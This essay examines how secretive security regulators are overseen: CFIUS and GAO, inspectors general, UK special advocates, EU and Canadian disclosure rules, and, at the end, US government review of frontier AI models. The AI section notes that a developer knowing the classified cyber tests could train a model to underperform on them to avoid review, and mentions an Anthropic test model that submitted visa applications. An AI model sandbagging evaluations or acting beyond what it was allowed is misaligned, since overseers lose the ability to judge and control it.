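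In April 2024 GAO reported that CFIUS needed an agreed process for deciding promptly how to respond to violations of mitigation agreements, the security conditions that companies accept in return for clearance. It also found that CFIUS needed to plan better for the staff who monitor the agreements. The Treasury increased the maximum penalty twentyfold later that year, but it had proposed an increase before GAO's report. Compliance visits fell in 2025, which, whatever the reason, does not suggest that monitoring has caught up with the workload.

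These reports show that auditors can learn a lot about whether a regulator can do its job from staff numbers, deadlines and unfinished enforcement cases, which officials can usually release without revealing secrets. Auditors can learn much less from this information about whether the regulator makes good decisions, because even a well-staffed committee can believe a bad intelligence report.

GAO has more trouble when it needs the intelligence itself. It can normally sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but Congress made an exception for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have long maintained that the congressional intelligence committees should oversee such work. A 2010 law required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access, which formally improved cooperation but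 left GAO dependent on the agencies' willingness to cooperate. GAO could therefore study how CFIUS's members use a threat analysis but be unable to force the intelligence agencies to show how they wrote it.

### How can an official report a secret problem?

An auditor may not know which file to request unless someone inside the agency points to it. An official who gives classified information to a reporter risks prison, so Congress created a lawful way to report concerns. Under the text of the law published by GovInfo, employees of intelligence agencies or their contractors who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

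In August 2019 an intelligence official used this procedure to complain about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it. He consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because it did not involve an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

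Atkinson disagreed, but he had no power to send the complaint himself. In September he told the intelligence committees that it existed, without revealing its contents. They demanded to see it, the dispute became public, and the administration released the complaint later that month. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The Office of Legal Counsel's reading had some basis in the statute's text. Congress had defined an urgent concern in terms of intelligence activities, and a President's conversation with a foreign leader is not obviously an intelligence activity. Dozens of inspectors general protested that the opinion would discourage other whistleblowers, because an official can't know in advance whether lawyers will decide that a complaint falls outside the definition. Their warning about this effect is persuasive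 even if the office read the statute correctly.

That definition matters for hybrid regulators. Suppose a Commerce official believes that CFIUS ignored a serious threat because the buyer had friends in the White House. The evidence may be classified, but approving a takeover is not an intelligence activity. Most Commerce staff couldn't use this procedure anyway, because Commerce is not an intelligence agency. The official can go to Commerce's inspector general, who must generally protect their identity, and the law forbids managers to retaliate. The inspector general could then write a seven-day letter, but the official would have no procedure of their own for taking the classified evidence to Congress.

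### The dismissals of January 2025

Congress had long let Presidents dismiss inspectors general and relied on publicity to prevent abuse. Since 2022 a President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale" before removing one. Congress also limited when an inspector general could be put on leave, so that an administration couldn't keep one from working during the notice period.

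On January 24, 2025, four days after President Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office dismissed inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, while press reports at the time usually gave 17. Their departments cut off their access to buildings and computers. Congress received neither the notice nor the explanation. Trump told reporters that he didn't know the people involved, but that "some people thought that some were unfair".

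Eight of them sued in February, including the inspectors general of the Defense and State Departments, which are both members of CFIUS. A group of senators supported them. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the government.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24 that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that the President could give the required notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She postponed deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled on the President's removal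 powers. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment.

Reyes's reasoning makes sense if the notice period mainly protects the inspector general's job, but the period also gives Congress a month to ask why the President wants someone removed, hold a hearing, and perhaps change the President's mind. Congress could not get that month back after the dismissals. Future Presidents now know that a court may find a removal without notice unlawful and still let it stand.

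The offices continued to operate, mostly under acting heads at first. Some people think acting inspectors general are more cautious, especially if they want the permanent job. Others respond that most are career auditors with the same legal powers and professional standards. The Congressional Research Service reports that vacancies remained high in 2025 and 2026, and that some of the offices had political appointees in management positions, which used to be very unusual. One early analysis found that some inspectors general published far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026. Staff cuts may explain part of the drop.

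Funding has also been a weakness. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release funds for the council that coordinates inspectors general. The council's public library of reports went offline for more than a month, along with several inspectors general's websites and online forms for reporting fraud. Inspectors general could still investigate during that time, but much of their published work was unavailable online. The budget office released money in November.

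### What did Trump v. Slaughter change?

The Supreme Court decision that Reyes was waiting for, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his priorities. By statute, he could dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-to-three majority that this protection was unconstitutional. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

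Roberts also appealed to accountability, arguing that voters can punish the President for what an agency does only if the President controls it. Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice and had left lower courts to guess who else the President could now dismiss.

The ruling changes little for CFIUS, since the President could already dismiss the cabinet secretaries who sit on it. It affects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more, because its members have the same statutory protection that Slaughter had. Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because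 the Court upheld its governors' protection in a separate case on the same day.

Most of the inspectors general relevant here had no such protection. The President appoints them and can remove them for any reason, so the dispute is about whether Congress can require notice and an explanation first. Slaughter did not decide that question. A duty to explain a dismissal is a much smaller burden than a ban on it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. But a President could argue that even a 30-day wait interferes with a power the Constitution gives to the President alone.

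The ruling does make it harder to achieve a stronger reform that some people have proposed, which would let Presidents dismiss inspectors general only for good cause. Supporters could say that an inspector general investigates and advises but doesn't regulate anyone, and the Court left open whether every office exercises executive power. Opponents could point out that inspectors general serve subpoenas on private companies and that some of their agents can make arrests. They could also argue that a protected inspector general who did poor work would be very hard to replace.

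GAO is better protected from the President than inspectors general are, because it belongs to Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person early. GAO can therefore criticise a President more safely, but it can't compel access to intelligence files. An inspector general has a stronger claim to see those files, but the President can fire one suddenly.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to combine access with independence. It is a five-member, bipartisan body inside the executive branch that reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its members and staff have security clearances, and it can examine several agencies at once. In January 2014 the board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a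 concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States, and a majority of members thought the programme was illegal. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a trial judge ruled that their removal was unlawful because Congress had meant the board to be independent. The D.C. Circuit put the ruling on hold that summer.

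After Slaughter, the best argument for protecting such a board from the President is that it only reviews and advises, and so may exercise no executive power. Even if a court accepted that argument, a President could still disable the board by leaving seats empty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to restrain commissions it can no longer protect from the President, since a commission without enough members can't act. That may be a useful limit on a regulator, but the same rule would stop the work of a board whose only job is to watch other agencies, while those agencies kept operating.

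## What do other democracies do differently?

Britain lets a security-cleared lawyer read the secret evidence against a company and argue on its behalf in a closed hearing. The EU's highest court requires governments to disclose at least the essence of their reasons. Canada has a review agency that can examine a security matter across departments. The United States has no full equivalent of any of these. But when investors have challenged security orders in British and Canadian courts, judges have mostly deferred to ministers, much as American judges defer to the President.

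### A lawyer who cannot report back

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation appeals, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Sikh activist had no effective way to contest the secret case for deporting him. In most other civil cases, officials still had to rely on public interest immunity, which Tomkins describes in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*. Under that doctrine, a judge can let the government withhold a document, but then neither side may use it. In 2011, in a case brought by former Guantanamo detainees, the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold closed civil trials without Parliament's permission.

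Parliament gave that permission in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. A case under the Act goes roughly like this:

1. The government or another party asks the judge to allow closed material. The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, who can talk freely with the company and its own lawyers until the closed material arrives.
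3. The judge and the special advocate receive the closed material. The company can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the judge's permission to send a substantive reply, and the government can object.
4. The advocate argues for moving material into the open. The judge must keep it closed if disclosure would damage national security, but must consider ordering a summary. If the government won't disclose something that the judge says it must, the judge can stop the government from relying on it or make the government concede a point.
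5. The judge hears the case partly in open court and partly in closed session, then writes two judgments. The company sees only the open one.

Using a special advocate is better than having a judge read the evidence alone, because the advocate's job is to challenge it. But, like an American lawyer with a clearance, the advocate can't ask the client about the evidence. Special advocates have also complained for years that, in practice, they can't call their own witnesses.

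The advocates have been among the procedure's harshest critics. A briefing by the legal charity JUSTICE (2012) quotes them as calling closed procedures "inherently unfair". According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012), the first version of the bill would have forced a judge to allow a closed procedure whenever any relevant material was sensitive, even if the judge thought the case could be tried fairly without one. Parliament then added the fairness test. Thirty-three advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the Act, sent a joint submission to an official review in 2021, according to one of them in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021).

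The Act required that review after five years, but ministers took nearly three more years to appoint a reviewer, the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley. The Society of Conservative Lawyers complained about the delay. The UK government made a submission to Ouseley but had still not published it when the advocates replied to it, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021). In its response to Ouseley's report, the government maintained that the procedure properly balances open justice against national security.

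Ministers' best argument is that excluding secret evidence altogether can be worse for both sides. The government may have to settle a claim it could have defended, or a claimant may lose the only documents that would prove the case. JUSTICE replied that public interest immunity already worked, but that reply is weaker for a regulator, which may need its secret evidence to defend an order.

A country doesn't need a parliamentary system to use special advocates. Congress could create them by statute, as it created the surveillance court's panel of outside lawyers.

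### When must the government give the gist?

A special advocate can do little for a client who doesn't know what to tell them. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a man known as AF, whom the government had placed under a control order restricting where he could live and whom he could meet. The judges held that AF must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if the evidence stayed secret. If the government would not disclose that much, it could not rely on the allegation. The Home Secretary lifted AF's control order a few months later.

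The rule comes from the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court's decision was wrong but felt bound to follow it.

British courts don't apply the rule in every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance after the police arrested two of his relatives. He was suing for discrimination, and the majority thought that a claim for money did not require the same minimum disclosure as a restriction on liberty. But in 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the minimum to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market. A company can therefore be entitled to the gist, at least when the government has seriously damaged its business.

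### When a government will not disclose

The EU Court of Justice went further in two judgments in the summer of 2013. The first concerned ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived in Britain for 15 years. While he was in Algeria in 2005, the British government cancelled his right to live in Britain. The tribunal that heard his appeal said publicly that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group in the 1990s, but it put its reasons for thinking him still dangerous in a closed judgment.

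The EU court held that a national judge must independently check the government's claim of secrecy, without presuming it valid. If secrecy is unjustified and the government refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge decides the case on the open evidence alone. If secrecy is justified, the government may keep the evidence closed but must tell the person the essence of its grounds. The judge must then consider whether the closed evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal treated disclosing the essence of the grounds as a minimum requirement that national security could not override.

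The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had only the committee's summary of its reasons, not the evidence behind them. It sent Kadi the summary, received his detailed rebuttal, and kept his assets frozen.

In Kadi II, the court held that the EU authorities must show that at least one of their reasons for sanctioning someone has a sufficiently solid factual basis. If they cannot or will not produce the evidence, the judges decide on the material they have. Kadi won because one allegation against him was too vague and the authorities produced no evidence to support the others, which he had disputed. The United Nations had already removed him from its sanctions list the previous October, which made the ruling less disruptive than it might have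 been.

Under these rulings, a government must sometimes choose between protecting its source and keeping its order, so it may lose even with a good secret case. In 2015 the EU's General Court adopted rules that let it consider secret security material the other party has not seen, if strictly necessary.

The EU rulings rest on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and in ZZ's case on EU rules about free movement, so American courts could not simply adopt them. Britain has not been bound by the Charter since it left the EU. But a country can base a similar rule on its own constitution. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court held that a non-citizen facing removal on security grounds must receive an "incompressible minimum" of information, and that the minister must withdraw any evidence whose secrecy prevents this.

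An American court could hold that due process requires a similar minimum, as the Ninth Circuit partly did for the Al Haramain charity. Kadi II would be much harder to apply to CFIUS, because it requires judges to test the facts behind a security finding, and Congress has barred courts from reviewing the President's findings.

### LetterOne and the broadband company

British courts can review whether an order to sell a company was justified. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, challenged such an order in court.

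In January 2021 LetterOne paid £100 for a company with no business yet, renamed it Upp, and began building a fibre broadband network in the east of England. A few weeks before the purchase, a senior official had told LetterOne that she could not imagine the government intervening. Parliament then passed the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which let ministers review some deals that had already closed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that May the government opened a review of the deal.

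LetterOne made three sets of written representations and held two video meetings with officials. It offered to accept restrictions on its access to Upp's data and sites, with independent audits. In December 2022 the Business Secretary ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp instead. The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Farbey 2024). LetterOne had accepted that its ownership created a security risk but argued that the restrictions would have dealt with it.

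Because LetterOne's property rights were at stake, Justice Farbey had to decide for herself whether the order was proportionate, including whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. But she gave the minister's view so much weight that, as she acknowledged, her review differed little in practice from asking whether his decision was rational. She reasoned that judges are poorly placed to predict security risks, and that an elected minister had decided personally after three other ministers had given their views.

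That second reason depends partly on British ministers normally sitting in Parliament, where other members can question them about their decisions. American cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress, and a President who signs a CFIUS order does not have to answer questions there.

LetterOne had learned little before the decision. In an October 2022 letter, the government told it that the risk came from Upp's ultimate owners and listed possible remedies, including a forced sale. Officials did not share their assessments of the risk, of the possible remedies or of LetterOne's arguments. The government released gists of all three only during the lawsuit, and another judge criticised it for initially laying them out to look like the original documents.

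At a closed hearing, that judge, Justice Swift, also asked the government for a public account of what the National Cyber Security Centre had contributed. LetterOne then learned that two of the centre's telecoms experts had concluded that the proposed restrictions would not reduce the risk "in any meaningful way". Swift refused LetterOne's request for the underlying correspondence, so the company did not learn the experts' reasons.

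LetterOne argued that if officials could safely release the gists in 2024, they could have released them in 2022, when a reply might have made a difference. It relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling for Bank Mellat, in which Lord Sumption had made much the same point. Farbey answered that fairness does not require officials to disclose as much before a decision as they must in later litigation. LetterOne had to show that the process was actually unfair, but it had known the gist of the risk and had been able to argue against a forced sale.

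Her answer is understandable if officials would otherwise face endless rounds of correspondence. But it gives a company less before the decision than Ralls and Hesai do, at least in principle, because those rulings require the government to hand over the unclassified evidence in advance. Once in court, LetterOne had more help than it would have had in a CFIUS case. Two special advocates had the full versions of the assessments and argued for the company in the closed session, whereas in a CFIUS case only the government could have discussed such material with the judges.

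Nobody outside that session can tell how much the advocates achieved. Farbey wrote that she reached her conclusions on the open evidence and that the closed material supported them. She explained how in a closed judgment, which LetterOne cannot read.

LetterOne sold Upp to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023 for less than the £143.7 million it had invested. LetterOne was allowed to appeal only on whether the government owed it compensation. Singh (2025) noted in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* that neither side had asked the Court of Appeal to look at the closed material. LetterOne argued that the court therefore had no security evidence to justify paying it less.

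The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights*, it found no clear European ruling that a state must compensate for value lost in this kind of forced sale. In *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation*, the law firm Paul, Weiss called the decision the third judgment on the 2021 Act and again saw significant deference to the government. The UK Supreme Court's case summary for *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) lists a further hearing, also about compensation, for November 10, 2026.

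### TikTok in Canada

The *Investment Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 1985) makes the government's investment orders final but expressly allows judicial review. TikTok sought judicial review after the Government of Canada (2024) ordered it to wind up its Canadian business. The order would have closed its offices in Toronto and Vancouver but left the app available to its 14 million Canadian users. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Canadian Foreign Investment Law*, TikTok argued that the decision was unreasonable and the process unfair, while the government kept its specific reasons secret.

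The Federal Court never ruled on those arguments. On January 21, 2026, Justice Russel Zinn set the order aside and sent the matter back to the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, in a short judgment that gave no reasons, BetaKit reported in *Court allows TikTok to continue operating in Canada, for now*. The government and TikTok had jointly requested this outcome, though some early reports treated it as a defeat for the government. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, described the result as effectively a settlement.

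In March 2026, Canada's Minister Joly let TikTok stay in the country. The Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026) lists the company's binding promises, which include tighter controls on access to Canadians' data, better protection for children, and an independent monitor to check the data controls.

Those promises may protect users better than closing the offices would have, because the app would have kept collecting data either way. But the public cannot tell whether officials changed their minds about the risk. The settlement came shortly after Prime Minister Mark Carney returned from China with a trade deal. *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa's shutdown order for TikTok* (2026) reports that The Canadian Press asked Joly's office whether the two were connected and had received no reply by publication.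 As with U.S. Steel in the United States, the government reconsidered before a judge could examine its first decision.

Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, got a ruling only on whether it could keep operating while its case continued. The government had given it 120 days to close its Canadian business. In September 2025 the court refused to suspend the order, finding that national security outweighed the company's commercial losses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Hikvision Canada Inc v. Canada (Attorney General)*. The judge issued her reasons confidentially and released a public version six days later (Furlanetto 2025, *Hikvision Canada Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)*). American courts can also release public versions of confidential reasons with little difficulty.

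### Who watches a security unit in a business department?

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament and can see highly classified material. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013, which also allows it to agree with the Prime Minister which other security work it can examine. The agreement lists particular government organisations. When ministers later gave security work to civilian departments, the new units were not on the list.

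Britain's unit for reviewing foreign investments began in the business department. While Parliament was debating the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the House of Lords voted to make the government report on its decisions to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The government had this change removed, arguing that the House of Commons committee that oversees the business department should review the decisions instead. It later agreed to give that committee some sensitive information. The Business Secretary wrote to the committee's chair on the day he ordered the sale of the broadband company Upp.

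Ministers had a fair point, because a committee that follows business policy is better able to judge whether a forced sale will damage investment. But its members lack the Intelligence and Security Committee's routine access to secret intelligence, so they can't easily judge whether the security case was sound. The Intelligence and Security Committee still objected in its 2023 report on China, after the unit had moved to the Cabinet Office. When oversight is defined by a list of organisations, a government can weaken it, even unintentionally, by moving work to an organisation that isn't on the list.

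Britain's committee also depends on the Prime Minister more than an American committee depends on the President. The Prime Minister nominates its members, and Parliament appoints them. The Prime Minister can also require the committee to remove material from its reports. In 2019 Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russia for publication before a general election, and the report came out the following July. That month the committee chose Julian Lewis as its chair instead of the government's preferred candidate, and Lewis's party expelled him from its parliamentary group for several months.

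Congress would gain little by copying that arrangement, since it already chooses its own committee members. It could instead adopt the remedy the British committee wanted and let the legislators who can read the intelligence oversee its use in any department.

### A reviewer that follows the file

Canada gave that kind of remit to a body of outside experts. The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, showed why it was needed. American officials sent Arar to Syria in 2002, where his jailers tortured him. A public inquiry found that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information that portrayed him as an Islamic extremist. Several Canadian agencies had been involved, but each existing watchdog either could examine only one of them or had too little power to examine any. In 2006 the inquiry recommended closer coordination between the bodies that review security work.

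Canada's Parliament created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency in 2019. It can review anything that the country's two main intelligence agencies do, and any national security or intelligence activity in any other federal department. A security unit therefore remains subject to review if it moves from one department to another. The agency also reviews how departments share security information with each other, which an inspector general confined to one department could cover only in part.

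By law, the agency can see classified and legally privileged information, but not Cabinet confidences, which include ministers' discussions and many of the papers prepared for them. The Canadian Cabinet formally makes the final orders in investment reviews, as it did for TikTok and Hikvision, so the agency could examine the intelligence advice that officials received but might not see how ministers weighed it. The agency's recommendations are also not binding.

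Canada publishes less than Britain about individual investment cases. The British government must give public notice of a final order, while Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *National security decisions* states that the minister can decide whether to announce one. A reviewer with access to the files can still examine cases the public doesn't know about.

Congress could create a body like Canada's without a parliamentary system and give it the same power to follow intelligence across departments. Protecting its members from removal would be harder. Canadian members serve fixed terms during good behaviour, so the government needs a reason to remove them early. After Trump v. Slaughter, Congress could not be confident that American courts would uphold the same protection for a reviewer inside the executive branch.

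## Who checks the US government's AI oversight today?

Few people outside the executive branch can check how the US government oversees advanced AI. Officials test new models, see some of them before release and ask companies to change or delay them. They do most of this by agreement with the companies. They decided not to publish the rules for these reviews, and the executive order behind the rules does not require reports to Congress. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic could sue over its formal exclusion from military contracts.

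### From the Commerce Department to the NSA

CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for safety and capabilities. Developers take part voluntarily. In May 2026 the department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A month later President Trump gave security agencies the larger role. His order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three bodies 60 days to design a new review process. They were the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. The process goes roughly like this:

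1. The agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House officials and other agencies.
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
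5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role under the executive order, through CAISI's parent institute. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with an earlier draft, which would have left the department out and given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted to cut that to 14 days.

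Trump's order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it sets up. The Next Web argues that classified tests, a secret threshold and a preview period add up to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. That overstates the legal position, since a developer may still release a model without showing it to anyone. Whether the process acts as a gate in practice depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to take part.

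### What is secret?

| Item | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The executive order | Everyone |
| The cyber tests | Classified, though agencies can share results with developers and researchers |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified, with the same exception |
| The framework, which sets the terms for government access | Companies taking part |
| CAISSI's reports on the models it tests | Nobody outside government since it stopped publishing them |
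| The deadlines in the White House Accord | Everyone |

The framework is the exception, because the order does not classify it. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents. An official told Axios that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House declined to comment.

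There are good reasons to hide the tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid review, and a foreign government could learn which hacking skills worry the NSA most. But those reasons hardly apply to rules about how officials must protect a company's model or who else can see it early.

Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, made a similar distinction on September 9 in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also worried about competition, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft while smaller developers outside the process could not read the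 final version. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies had been invited.

The White House had not released the framework by October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter from two senators.

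### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

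The companies set dates for these promises in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

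The auditors have no deadline. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that in November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

The auditors could still give the public or the government useful information about the companies, but they do not check the government. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI would not show whether the NSA had misjudged an OpenAI model.

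A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force negotiates with the companies over the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

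The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and the President's science advisers will write a report on AI risks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

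Its leaders warned the companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting. The companies had reason to take the warning seriously even without new rules, because Michael's department had already shown, in Anthropic's case, what it could do to a supplier it distrusted.

### Who does CAISSI answer to?

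CAISSI officially answers to the Commerce Secretary, but it has had trouble keeping a director. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also CAISSI's acting director. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October 12 report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

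On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead issued a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and American leadership.

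The two accounts describe a similar shift of control. Both rely on unnamed sources, though the sources seem to be different people. Neither shows that anyone has changed a test result. An informal arrangement may leave no document stating who can instruct CAISSI's staff, which would make such a change harder to detect. The Commerce Secretary could then have to answer to Congress for work that White House officials were directing.

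### What has Congress asked for?

Members of Congress have mostly asked questions by letter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on AI models while the officials carried out Trump's order. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Lawmakers also criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" that month, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

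Members of both parties have made these requests. On September 24 Senator Todd Young, a Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers to better understand the security threats (Gold 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The two Democratic senators who wrote in October asked how much the industry had influenced the unpublished framework. Gold described their letter as part of a "sustained push for answers", which suggests that earlier requests had not given Democrats what they wanted.

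Legislators have received some information from AI companies. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief them on the company's next models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). An accurate company briefing may still leave unanswered the questions that legislators most need to ask the government, such as what the NSA's tests found and who saw the results.

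CFIUS has to certify its clearances to some members of Congress. Trump's order has no such requirement for AI models. If the NSA reviews a model and raises no objection, nobody has to tell Congress. Senators in the minority can write letters, but they normally need support from the majority to issue a subpoena.

### The pause on cryptography research

The clearest example of oversight by request concerns research into breaking encryption. Since the summer of 2026, at least three AI companies had been privately telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind it. VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

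The New York Times broke the news on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by the next day.

On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government first. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause.

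A day later, Reuters reported that there had been one. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), its two sources said that Anthropic had put such work on hold in October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The companies' silence does not settle the matter, but the reports together suggest that all three probably stopped at least some of their research, which readers could not have learned from the joint statement alone.

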